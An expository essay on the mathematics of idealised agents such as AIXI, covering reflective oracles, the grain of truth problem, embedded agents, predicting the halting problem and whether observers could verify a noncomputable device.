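AIXI is noncomputable, so if an AIXI agent's environment contains a second AIXI agent whose actions are revealed in the first agent's percepts, then in general no program can emulate that environment. Like the halting quiz, the environment is noncomputable but always responds, so it lies outside the first agent's class and has no weight in its mixture. The same is true for the second agent, whose environment contains the first. The theorems about AIXI's predictions assume that the true environment has positive weight, so they don't apply here. Two AIXI agents might still play well, but the theory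 doesn't guarantee it.

### The grain of truth problem

A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the policies that the other players actually follow. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if every player in an infinitely repeated game has such beliefs and acts optimally on them, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own policy.

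The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates it with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every policy in the example's small class cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The class has one policy for each possible round, and one that never defects first.

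Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1. A player who defects alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. Each round counts 10% less than the one before. One player believes that the other will either never defect first or will start defecting in round 10. The player has three main options in round 9, whose values we can measure from that round:

| Plan | If the other never defects first | If the other defects in round 10 |
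|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the other defects | 30 | 11.1 |
| Defect from round 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Defect from round 10 | 14.7 | 12 |

The first plan is best if the chance that the other player never defects first is above about 10%. Below that, defecting from round 9 is best. Either way, the best policy is in the class, and Leike and colleagues note that this is true whatever the player's beliefs about the class.

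Adding a single policy to the class can spoil this. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last action. A player who has defected against it can restore cooperation by cooperating twice in a row, accepting one bad round. No policy in the enlarged class does this, because the original policies never cooperate again after a defection, and Tit for Tat would answer the other player's retaliation with another defection.

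A class that contains only the policies of one Nash equilibrium solves the problem trivially, because the players have nothing to learn. The class of all policies includes every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each policy a positive weight. The class of all computable policies is countable, but a best response to a mixture of them may be noncomputable.

### How a reflective oracle works

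Fallenstein and colleagues found a way for programs to get information about each other without contradiction. They used a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device, like a halting oracle, that any program can query. Programs can use randomness, and the oracle's answers can also be random.

1. A query consists of a program, an input and a fraction p. It asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p on that input. The program may itself consult the same oracle.
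2. If the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer must be "yes".
3. If the program outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer must be "no".
4. In every other case, the answer may be "yes", "no" or a random choice between them.

The last rule applies when p is exactly the program's probability of outputting 1. It can also apply when the program sometimes runs forever, as in two of the cases below.

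| Program | Answer must be "yes" | Answer must be "no" | Either answer is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 or 0, each with probability 1/2 | p below 1/2 | p above 1/2 | p = 1/2 |
| Outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, otherwise runs forever | p below 0.3 | p above 0.5 | p from 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Always runs forever | Never | Never | Every p |

The usual diagonal argument would use a program that queries whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Any fixed answer would be wrong. But suppose the answer is "yes" with probability q, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above 1/2, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the answer would always have to be "no" and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, the answer would always have to be "yes" and q would be 1. So q must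 be exactly 1/2, in which case the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and a random answer is allowed.

Changing the threshold doesn't bring the contradiction back. If the threshold is 0.6 instead, the answer is "yes" with probability 0.4, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.6. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that one set of answers can satisfy the rules for all programs at once.

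An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, left and right, whose expected rewards L and R are both between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (R − L + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. It goes right if the answer is "yes" and left if it is "no". If one action is better, the answer must favour it. If they are tied, the answer may be random, but either choice is optimal, so ties don't cause the difficulty they cause for ordinary programs.

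The agent makes one query and never runs its opponents, so it always acts. When two such agents play matching pennies, each must choose heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in any one-round game, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the players reach, so sharing an oracle partly coordinates them.

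### Why a program can approach one

No program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities, even to within 1/3. If one could, a second program could use it to estimate the probability of a "yes" to the question about itself and then do the opposite. The second program would be deterministic, so the rules would require that probability to be 0 or 1. An estimate within 1/3 would be enough to tell which, so the program's behaviour would make the oracle's answer wrong.

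Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is nevertheless limit computable. Their program numbers all the queries and searches for consistent answers:

1. At level k, it drafts answers to the first k queries. Each answer is a probability of "yes", rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
2. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps each, using the draft whenever they consult the oracle, and checks whether the results so far break any rule.
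3. If the draft passes, the program extends it to level k + 1, where it may adjust the earlier answers by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹.
4. If no extension passes, the program goes back and tries a different draft.

Each level has finitely many drafts, and because a reflective oracle exists, at least one sequence of drafts continues forever. The program therefore returns to each level only finitely often, and its answers converge. The search resembles the black king's climb in infinite chess, except that the program can turn back from a dead end.

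A limit-computable reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can solve the halting problem whichever reflective oracle it is given. The oracle's answers about a program that runs forever are unconstrained, so they may match its answers about a program that halts.

Other reflective oracles can hold far more information, because those unconstrained answers can encode anything. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. With a suitable reflective oracle, a program could even emulate the halting quiz.

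### Players that learn about each other

The class that Leike and colleagues propose contains every environment that a program can emulate with a particular reflective oracle. If a program might run forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to actual percepts, so the environment always responds. The class includes all computable environments and a mixture of its own members. A program with the same oracle can compute an optimal policy for this mixture, so a player who considers the whole class possible can be part of another player's environment, which gives the players a grain of truth.

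Leike and colleagues prove that if the players know the game and one another's policies, every computable game has mutually optimal policies that are limit computable. If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth may not be enough to lead them to such policies. For example, suppose two Bayesian agents repeatedly play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and the second always plays heads. Either could win every round by changing its policy, but neither tries because each starts out strongly believing that any change would lead to zero reward forever.

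Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this. Leike and colleagues prove that there are limit-computable players using Thompson sampling for which, in any computable game, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of the best response approaches 1. The players may still be wrong about what would happen in histories they never reach.

Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, find that it had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They construct the missing class of policies and a policy in it that gives positive weight to all the others. They also prove that Bayesian players who know their own payoffs and see one another's moves come close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game. The players don't have to know that their opponents are Bayesian, as the earlier paper had claimed.

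For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues give a more complete proof that covers any finite number of actions. The players can start without knowing that they have opponents. The prior weights must be computable with the oracle and add up to exactly 1, because otherwise Thompson sampling might fail to pick an environment.

These theorems seem to conflict with a result that Dean Foster and Peyton Young published in 2001. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if both choices seem equally good. If we change the payoffs by small random amounts, exact ties have probability zero, so the players stop randomising. Then they can't both predict each other correctly, because one of them would exploit the prediction. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem because their class is countable and excludes changes by arbitrary real numbers. In the remaining games, the oracle can fill in missing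 probabilities so that the choices are exactly tied.

All the players must also share one reflective oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. They suggest this assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They leave open whether the grain of truth problem has very different solutions, and whether any noncomputable distribution is computable with every reflective oracle.

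### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI predicts its percepts but treats its own actions as choices made from outside the world. The most direct way to put the agent inside it is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, including actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this agent joint AIXI. Its prior covers actions produced by programs, but the agent is noncomputable, so its actions may not fit any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst possible sequence of actions.

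Joint AIXI can fail to predict even a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the action just taken. For some noncomputable sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the correct percept repeatedly falls below some fixed number less than 1. Most of the missing probability goes to the possibility that the history ends, not to the wrong percept. If we rescale the predictions so that they add up to 1, the agent learns any deterministic computable environment that keeps responding. Whether this works for random environments is an open question. No one has shown that joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure.

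*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also has agents predict their own actions, but uses reflective oracles to give them a grain of truth. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that contains both the agent's policy and its environment. Universes with shorter descriptions get more weight, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. An agent's own choices are therefore evidence about what others will do. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical copies, such an agent can expect its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates, whereas an agent that considers only what its choice causes would defect.

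The paper proves that these agents come close to a state in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. The proof applies to idealised agents, which need a noncomputable oracle.

Wyeth and colleagues apply reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its future actions instead of planning them. Catt and colleagues, who proposed Self-AIXI in 2023, assumed that its policy belongs to the class of policies it considers, but they didn't construct such a class, and reflective oracles provide one. The argument that Self-AIXI approaches optimal behaviour also needs a technical condition on histories that the agent doesn't reach, and nobody has shown that any pair of policy and environment classes satisfies it.

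*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) places a limited agent inside a computable world, with Conway's Game of Life as the example. The agent is a finite pattern of cells that reads inputs at its boundary, updates its internal state and produces outputs. A program can run the whole grid, including the agent, for any number of steps. For the agent, the rest of the grid is a POMDP with infinitely many states. Because the agent's memory is finite, it can't emulate the whole world from inside.

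Lewandowski and colleagues define "interactivity" as the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so given its past behaviour as input. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. It is the agent's goal in this work, and it is noncomputable in general, even though the world is computable. For a finite agent, an exhaustive search could calculate it, but would need more resources than the agent has.

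Lewandowski and colleagues therefore replace program length with prediction error, and compare a predictor that keeps learning with one that has stopped. In their experiments, a deep network with only linear layers sustained its interactivity, but one with nonlinear units didn't. They prove that an agent seeking to maximise this prediction-based version of interactivity does worse if it stops learning. They don't prove the broader claim that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting, which they describe as speculative.

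## How well can an agent do in a world that no program emulates?

No computable agent answers every question in the halting quiz correctly, but some come very close. An agent's score depends on the order of the questions and the penalty for each mistake.

### Mistakes in the halting quiz

We saw that an emulator with a computable deadline is wrong about infinitely many programs, because otherwise a table of corrections would solve the halting problem. A computable agent in the quiz also guesses wrong infinitely often, even though each percept shows whether its last guess was right. If it made only finitely many mistakes, every percept after the last one would be a 1. A program could then continue from the history up to that point without the environment, by running the agent and sending it a 1 after each guess, and the agent's guesses would solve the halting problem.

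*Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) shows that every halting tester (a program meant to determine whether other programs halt) fails on infinitely many programs. But no single program makes every tester fail, because we can write the right answer for any given program into a tester's code.

An agent can make infinitely many mistakes and still get only a tiny share of its guesses wrong. For example, if it runs each program until a deadline and guesses that any program still running will never halt, it is wrong only about those that halt later.

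An agent that learns from its percepts can do better if the questions come in a helpful order. Suppose that in the quiz, questions about 1,000 helper programs come before each batch of 1,000 programs. Helper j runs all the programs in the batch in parallel and halts once j of them have halted.

- The agent guesses "yes" for each helper in turn until it is wrong. If exactly 612 programs in the batch halt, this happens at helper 613.
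- The agent now knows that the number is 612, so it correctly guesses "no" for the remaining helpers.
- It runs the batch until 612 programs have halted, then guesses "yes" for those and "no" for the others.

The agent makes at most one mistake in 2,000 guesses. If each batch is larger than the one before, the share of wrong guesses approaches 0.

### Judging programs by their code

Most research on this question concerns testers that are given only a program's code and get no feedback. How often they are right depends heavily on the programming language. Valmari describes a variant of C++ in which a program halts at once unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Every C++ program has an equivalent in this language, but a tester that only checks for the spaces is right about nearly all programs.

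Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, found a similar effect in a common model of Turing machines. The tape has a left end, where the head starts, and the computation breaks off if the head moves past it. They prove that a fast program can decide halting for a set of machines whose share of all n-state machines approaches 100% as n grows. The proof treats the head's movement as a random walk:

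1. For any fixed number of steps k, nearly all machines with enough states enter a new state at each of their first k steps.
2. Among the machines that have behaved identically so far and have just entered a new state, half move left next and half move right.
3. A random walk that starts at the end of the tape falls off with probability 1. Half of such walks fall off at the first step, about 92% within 99 steps and about 99.2% within 9,999.
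4. When n is large, nearly every machine therefore falls off before it repeats a state. A tester can discover this by running the machine for n steps.

The tester does well because almost all the machines crash, so we can infer little from its success about programs that anyone would want to run. Hamkins and Miasnikov don't count falling off the tape as halting. If they did, almost all machines would halt. They compare this sensitivity to convention with C++, where almost every program would be trivial if texts that don't compile counted as programs.

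The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions. A tester can still rule out halting for machines that have no rule leading to the halt state. Each of a machine's 2n rules avoids that state with probability n/(n + 1), so for large n these machines make up about 1/e² (13.5%) of all machines. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, describe it as an open question whether a tester's success rate can approach 100% in this model.

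They also prove that in an optimal language, every tester's failure rate on programs of up to n bits stays above some positive number once n is large enough. A language is optimal if its shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one in any other language. The variant of C++ with the spaces is not optimal, because it doubles the length of programs.

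The proof uses the number H of programs of up to n bits that halt. As before, we can use H to find out which of these programs halt, and then compute a string that none of them outputs. Any program for that string must have more than n bits, so H must take about n bits to describe. But a tester that failed on only one program in 2ᵈ would give a close estimate of H, which about n − d more bits would correct. So d can't keep growing with n. The same limit applies to testers that toss coins.

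### A guarantee for every sequence

Log loss, unlike a count of mistakes, takes into account how confident a predictor was. If a predictor gives probability p to the bit that then occurs, its log loss for that bit is log₂(1/p). This is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, about 0.15 bits for 0.9 and about 3.3 bits for 0.1. The probability P that the predictor gives to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each bit that occurs, so its total log loss over the sequence is log₂(1/P).

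The universal mixture, the weighted average on which AIXI relies, gives every computable predictor a positive weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows how a guarantee follows from this:

1. Suppose a predictor has weight w in the mixture and gives probability P to the sequence so far.
2. The mixture's probability for the sequence is a sum that includes wP. No other term is negative, so the sum is at least wP.
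3. The mixture's total log loss is therefore at most log₂(1/(wP)), which equals log₂(1/P) + log₂(1/w).

The mixture's loss therefore never exceeds the predictor's by more than log₂(1/w), however long the sequence is. If the weight w is 1/2²⁰, the limit is 20 bits. The proof doesn't assume that a program generated the sequence.

For example, suppose a mixture contains two predictors, each with weight 1/2. One always assigns probability 3/4 to a 1, and the other always assigns it 1/2. For the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, the first predictor's probability is 27/256 and the second's is 16/256, so the mixture's is 43/512. The total losses are 3.25 bits for the first predictor, 4 for the second and 3.57 for the mixture. The mixture loses 0.33 bits more than the better predictor here, and it can never lose more than 1 bit more on any sequence.

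Sterkenburg separates two reasons for calling such a mixture universal. One is that its predictions converge to the true probabilities if the data come from a computable source. The other is that it predicts about as well as any predictor a person could program. Only the second reason applies in a noncomputable world, because it makes an assumption about people's methods rather than about the world. But the mixture is itself noncomputable, so it is not a method people can use, and Sterkenburg concludes that no truly universal prediction method exists.

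The mixture predicts the answers in the halting quiz very well. As we saw, a program can work out the first thousand answers from a ten-bit count of how many of the programs halt. Similarly, it can work out the first 2ᵏ answers from k and a count of about k bits. For every k, the mixture therefore contains a predictor that gets the first 2ᵏ answers right and whose weight is not much less than 1/2ᵏ. For the first million answers, the mixture's total log loss is at most about 30 bits plus the length of the fixed part of the program. Each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit to the loss, so the same limit applies to the number of wrong guesses. Doubling the length of the quiz raises the limit by only about 1.

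### A sequence built to defeat the mixture

Abram Demski objected that the mixture assumes a computable universe. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Wei Dai (2009) agreed and argued that no probability distribution can be truly universal. Given any distribution and an extremely small number with a short name, the phrase "the first object whose probability is below that number" describes an object briefly, so a universal distribution ought to give that object a higher probability.

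Yudkowsky replied that the mixture's purpose is to match every computable way of predicting the universe, whether or not the universe is computable. Dai answered with a sequence in which the next bit is 1 if the mixture considers 0 more likely, and 0 otherwise. The sequence is well defined, but no program can generate it, because doing so requires the mixture's predictions.

The mixture guesses wrong every time. A predictor that always guesses 0 is right whenever the mixture guesses 1. This happens infinitely often, because if the mixture guessed 0 forever from some point on, the sequence would be all 1s from there, and the mixture would learn to guess 1. The always-0 predictor's lead in correct guesses therefore grows without limit.

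Yudkowsky pointed out that the guarantee concerns log loss, not the number of correct guesses. He expected the mixture's probabilities to approach 1/2, so the mixture would lose only a finite amount more than a predictor that treats the sequence as fair coin flips.

This follows from the guarantee. The fair-coin predictor loses exactly 1 bit on each prediction, and the mixture loses at least 1 bit because it never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2. But the mixture's total loss can exceed the fair-coin predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the fair-coin predictor's weight in the mixture. If w is 1/2¹⁰, for example, the mixture can give the actual bit a probability of 0.4 or less at most 31 times.

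The guarantee also implies that about half the bits are 0. Suppose 60% of the first n bits were 0. A predictor that always gave 0 a probability of 0.6 would lose only about 0.97n bits. For large n, the mixture's loss would also have to be less than n, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any other lasting imbalance.

| Predictor | Correct guesses | Total log loss after n bits |
|---|---|---|
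| Universal mixture | None | Between n and n + log₂(1/w) |
| Gives each bit probability 1/2 and guesses 0 | About half | n |
| Is certain of 0 every time | About half | Infinite after the first 1 |

So Dai and Yudkowsky were both right about this sequence. The mixture does almost as well as any computable predictor when measured by log loss, but as badly as possible when measured by the number of correct guesses.

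### Bets with noncomputable stakes

Dai replied that a person can use noncomputable quantities without calculating them. Suppose someone believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/S(100), where S(100) is the hundredth Busy Beaver number, and that a correct bet on 0 pays S(101). The bet is clearly attractive, although nobody can work out either number. Demski suggested describing such beliefs as incompletely specified probabilities, about which a person can prove some facts but not others.

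This example doesn't defeat the mixture, because any single Busy Beaver number is computable. Yudkowsky asked for a more natural case that didn't involve an adversary more intelligent than the agent, and Dai proposed a game based on infinitely many of these numbers. The game uses a sequence of bits made up of S(1) 1s and a 0, then S(2) 1s and a 0, and so on for S(4), S(8) and each further power of 2. In each round, the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 always pays 1/2¹⁰⁰.

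After the first few runs, a person can see that always betting on 1 is best, because the tiny payments will add up to far more than 1 by the time the next 0 arrives. Dai argued that an agent using the mixture would keep betting on 0 at points with a short description, such as when the current run is exactly twice as long as the last one, because it would give a 0 there a probability above 1/2¹⁰⁰. These bets would usually be wrong. Each loses very little, but Dai claimed that the losses would add up to infinity.

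This doesn't contradict the log-loss guarantee. A predictor that gives 0 a very low probability at those points has a slightly lower log loss while the 1s continue, but a high loss when a 0 comes. In Dai's game, a player who fails to foresee a 0 misses a payment of at most 1, however surprising the 0 was.

### From predicting to acting

Dai's first sequence shows how a choice can depend on a negligible difference in probability. Changing a probability from 0.499 to 0.501 hardly affects the log loss, but it reverses the guess. An agent can solve this particular problem by tossing coins, provided the environment can't foresee the tosses. Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, refer to standard methods that combine the advice of many predictors with random choices. With these methods, in suitable classes, the expected number of mistakes beyond those of the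 best predictor grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Coin tosses don't help when a single mistake greatly reduces later rewards. Suppose, for example, that the first wrong guess in the halting quiz ends all rewards. Every computable agent eventually makes a wrong guess, so its average reward approaches 0. The policy that always gives the correct answer receives 1 in every cycle. In the original quiz with the helper programs, a computable agent's average reward can approach 1.

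Acting also differs from predicting because an agent's actions affect what it observes. The guarantee compares predictors on the same sequence, but two policies usually produce different histories. An agent can predict the consequences of the actions it takes very well while being badly wrong about the actions it doesn't take.

As we saw, AIXI may never leave a lazy routine, such as always guessing "no" in the ordinary halting quiz, if its weights strongly favour environments that punish any change. It would learn to predict its percepts with small log loss, so it would usually predict correctly when a program will halt and "no" will receive 0. But it would still guess "no" and miss the reward for every program that halts.

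In a later post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai asks whether the mixture is still good enough in practice. An AI that approximated it might do as well as any other agent people could build, even if its beliefs about noncomputable worlds were wrong. The log-loss guarantee supports this view for prediction but doesn't show whether it holds for agents that act.

### Learning part of a noncomputable world

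A program may be able to predict part of a world even if no program can predict all of it. Suppose two sources take turns sending bits, and the second always repeats the bit the first has just sent. If the first source's sequence is noncomputable, no program generates the combined sequence, but a very simple program can predict every second bit.

The log-loss guarantee shows that the mixture learns this pattern in some cases. A predictor that gives each new bit probability 1/2 and copies it for the repeat loses n bits over n pairs, so the mixture loses at most n + log₂(1/w). If the new bits come from coin tosses, then with probability 1 the mixture's loss on them can fall below n by only a limited number of bits, so its total loss on the repeats is limited too. But if the new bits are partly predictable, its loss on them may be much lower, and it could then keep predicting the repeats badly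 without exceeding the bound.

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) prove a theorem that holds for every sequence. If a program reads the history and, at each step, either correctly predicts the next bit or makes no prediction, then the mixture's probability for the correct bit approaches 1 at the steps where the program makes a prediction. This applies to learning to label images of handwritten characters, where the labels may follow a simple rule even if no computable distribution describes the images.

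The theorem requires rescaling the mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1 so that they add up to 1, as with joint AIXI. Lattimore and colleagues show that without this step, the probability of the correct repeat doesn't always converge to 1, because the probability the mixture assigns to the sequence ending can repeatedly become substantial.

The theorem undermines the examples in Dai's betting game. Apart from a few early runs, a run of 1s never ends when it is exactly twice as long as the previous one. A program can recognise when a run reaches this length and correctly predict another 1. The mixture's probability of a 0 at these points therefore approaches 0 and eventually stays below 1/2¹⁰⁰, so the agent stops betting on 0. The same is true of the other points Dai lists. If the agent keeps losing forever, it must lose at points that no program can reliably recognise from the history.

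The theorem requires a program that always decides whether to make a prediction. A program that predicts "yes" in the halting quiz after seeing program n halt is never wrong, but it never finishes if program n runs forever. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for programs like this. But the mixture can learn to predict the outputs of arbitrary programs if the sequence includes only programs that produce an output.

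Their proof relied on an unpublished result and didn't show how quickly the mixture learns. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the first bounds on the speed. If a 20-bit program generates the whole sequence, the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong bits add up to at most about 14, plus a small correction. When a computable pattern covers only some of the bits, this sum can be infinite, even for simple repeats, but it grows very slowly. The sum of the squares of these probabilities is always finite.

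Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate this with two people who are asked whether the sun will ever fail to rise. The first sees only past sunrises and random bits. The second also receives a bit each day from an unexplained source. Both become more and more certain that the sun will rise tomorrow. But for some noncomputable sequences of extra bits, the second person can become convinced that the sun will fail to rise on some future day. The set of such sequences has probability zero under every computable distribution.

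An agent can avoid this problem by treating the unpredictable bits as inputs instead of predicting them. The sum of the errors is then finite again. AIXI's mixture treats the agent's own actions this way, but it still has to predict every percept.

### When every hypothesis is computable

A learner can face a noncomputable world even if all its hypotheses are computable. Kalociński and Steifer study a game in which an adversary repeatedly names a number, the learner guesses whether its label is 0 or 1, and the adversary reveals the label. All the labels revealed so far must agree with at least one hypothesis in a given class, but the adversary may switch hypotheses at any time.

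For example, let hypothesis s give program n the label 1 if program n halts within s steps and 0 otherwise. Each hypothesis is computable, and a program can list them all. But the adversary can give the true halting answer for every program by switching to ever larger values of s. Any finite set of these answers agrees with some hypothesis, though no single hypothesis gives them all.

A noncomputable learner can succeed in this game by adding the true halting answers to its list of hypotheses. It moves to the next hypothesis whenever the current one makes a mistake, and after finitely many mistakes it reaches one that is always right. A computable learner makes infinitely many mistakes if the adversary gives the true halting answers for all programs in order, as in the quiz. Kalociński and Steifer prove that there are classes of hypotheses for which a noncomputable learner can succeed but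 no computable learner can. They also cite a result that if a program can list the hypotheses and some learner can keep its mistakes below a fixed number, then a computable learner can too.

### Computable beliefs about halting

The universal mixture is noncomputable, so we can't infer from its success in the halting quiz what a program can learn about halting. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced a computable method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day. It treats the probabilities as market prices. A share in "machine m halts" is worth 1 if m halts and 0 if it doesn't. The method sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

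Suppose a program can quickly list one machine for each day, and all the machines halt. The price of "machine n halts" on day n then approaches 1, even if the machines would take far too long to run. If the price kept falling to 0.9 or below, a trader could buy shares each time and gain at least 0.1 per share.

If all the machines run forever and the axioms prove this for each one, the probability that the method assigns to "machine n halts" on day n approaches 0 as n grows. Even if the axioms can't prove it, the probability assigned on day n to "machine n halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for any computable function f, however fast f grows.

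An agent could play the halting quiz by guessing "yes" whenever the current price is above 1/2. It would be wrong infinitely often, because this method is computable. When the axioms neither prove nor disprove that a machine halts, the price converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. For example, the 372-state machine described earlier runs forever, but a logical inductor that uses the axioms of Peano arithmetic gives its halting a price that does not converge to 0.

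## Could the physical world be noncomputable, and could an observer find out?

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that aliens visit Earth and report that some laws of physics are noncomputable. They sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, each answering one query an hour. Nobody may open a box, but a free sample passes every test that scientists can devise. The AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids people to buy the boxes. It uses a universal prior, which gives weight only to computable worlds, so it considers a halting oracle impossible and concludes that the sample has been right so far by chance.

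Most people would eventually believe the aliens. Dai infers that the universal prior doesn't fully capture how we learn from evidence.

### What the AI would believe

The AI has no reason to attribute the answers to chance. A commenter on *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* points out that any finite record fits some computable world, such as one in which the box contains a table of the right answers. As in the halting quiz, a count of the programs that halt can replace the table. If the scientists asked about programs in numerical order, the AI would soon predict the box's answers very well.

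In a variant from the same discussion, the aliens sell a sheet of paper listing the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a universal machine halts when it runs a program generated by coin tosses. No program much shorter than the list can generate these digits. People slowly verify the first few, but the commenter argues that however many matched, the universal prior would still give the next digit only a 50% chance of being correct.

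That would be true of an observer who had never seen the sheet. But the AI has read it, and a very short program can predict that each verified digit will match the one on the sheet. After 20 matches, the odds favouring this hypothesis over the hypothesis that the matches are coin tosses have grown by a factor of about a million. The AI would therefore expect the next digit to match too, as the log-loss guarantee suggests.

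The AI and the scientists can still disagree about answers that nobody will check. Ben Goertzel (2005) replied to Dai that a finite mind can't tell "uncomputable" from "uncomputable within my resources", and so should give both the same probability. This is reasonable if probabilities concern only future observations. But Dai asks whether the box is right on every program, including those no one could ever test. The buyers don't need to settle this, because they only need correct answers to the questions they will ask.

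### What tests can show

No finite series of tests can verify an ordinary calculator either. A comment in *from the weird math questions department* gives the example of a box that adds correctly up to some huge number and then outputs garbage. But the universal prior gives a large weight to the simplest explanation of a working calculator, that it always adds correctly, while giving no weight to the explanation that the halting box always answers correctly.

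Suppose an ideal observer who knows all the right answers assigns a prior probability of one in a billion to the box being a true oracle, and divides the rest among computable worlds as the universal prior does. No computable world produces every right answer, so the total probability of the record under the computable worlds falls towards 0 as the record grows. The observer eventually becomes almost certain that the box is an oracle. Dai's AI never does, even with the same record, because its prior probability for an oracle is zero.

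Real scientists can check only some of the answers. If the box reports that a program halts, they can run it, though it may take too long. If the box reports that a program never halts, they need a proof. Friedman (2004), in *Crystal Ball Theory*, described a similar device left in the Nevada desert by "hyperaliens". Davis (2004), in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, noted that Friedman avoided the usual conceptual problems by limiting the device to small Turing machines. A finite table could store all its answers. But Davis asked whether anyone would accept Goldbach's conjecture as proved if the device reported that a machine searching for a counterexample never halts. He added that "it would be another matter" if the aliens explained how the device worked.

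Observers could in principle refute some claims that only a noncomputable box can satisfy. Suppose the aliens promise that, for any program that halts with output 0 or 1, their box will give that output. For all other programs, it may give either 0 or 1. If the box gives a wrong answer, we can find out by running the program for long enough. No program can replace the box, because we could write a second program that runs the replacement on the second program's own code and outputs the opposite answer.

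But no test can single out the halting oracle:

1. Suppose a program T questions any yes-or-no box. It rejects the box after finitely many answers if the box differs from the true oracle, and never rejects the true oracle.
2. To find out whether program n halts, write down every possible list of answers of length 1, then of length 2, and so on, and run T on each for longer and longer.
3. T eventually rejects every endless list with the wrong answer about program n. By König's lemma, there is some length at which T has rejected all the lists with that wrong answer.
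4. The other answer must then be correct. This would solve the halting problem, so T does not exist.

Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, look for practical ways to test for it. One approach uses interactive proofs, in which a checker asks random questions that a fraudulent device would probably get wrong. Suppose a box outputs that two networks have different structures. The checker secretly picks one at random, scrambles its labels and has the box identify it. If the structures were the same, the box's answers would be random guesses, with about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

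Protocols like this work for every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They can't establish that a box solves the halting problem, since a long enough finite computation could find answers that satisfy the checker.

Leitsch and colleagues also suggest asking about programs whose behaviour people have already proved. If the box's response time didn't depend on how hard the proofs were, it would behave differently from ordinary proof-searching programs. This wouldn't verify the oracle, because the aliens might have prepared a table of answers. But a table for all programs of up to 1,000 bits would have about 2¹⁰⁰¹ entries, and using a count instead would require impossibly long waits. A small, fast box that handled such programs would therefore be evidence of unfamiliar physics, though that physics might still be computable.

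### Can a prior include every describable world?

Dai points out that giving the programs in the AI's prior access to a halting oracle only moves the problem up a level, because the new prior gives zero probability to a device that solves the halting problem for programs with that oracle.

Dai therefore proposed measuring an object's complexity by its descriptions in a formal language for set theory. If the language has n symbols, each description of length l adds n^(−l) to the object's weight. With 20 symbols, for example, a ten-symbol description adds about one ten-trillionth. No description can be the beginning of another, because otherwise the weights could add up to more than 1. The halting quiz and the harder quizzes all have short descriptions in this language.

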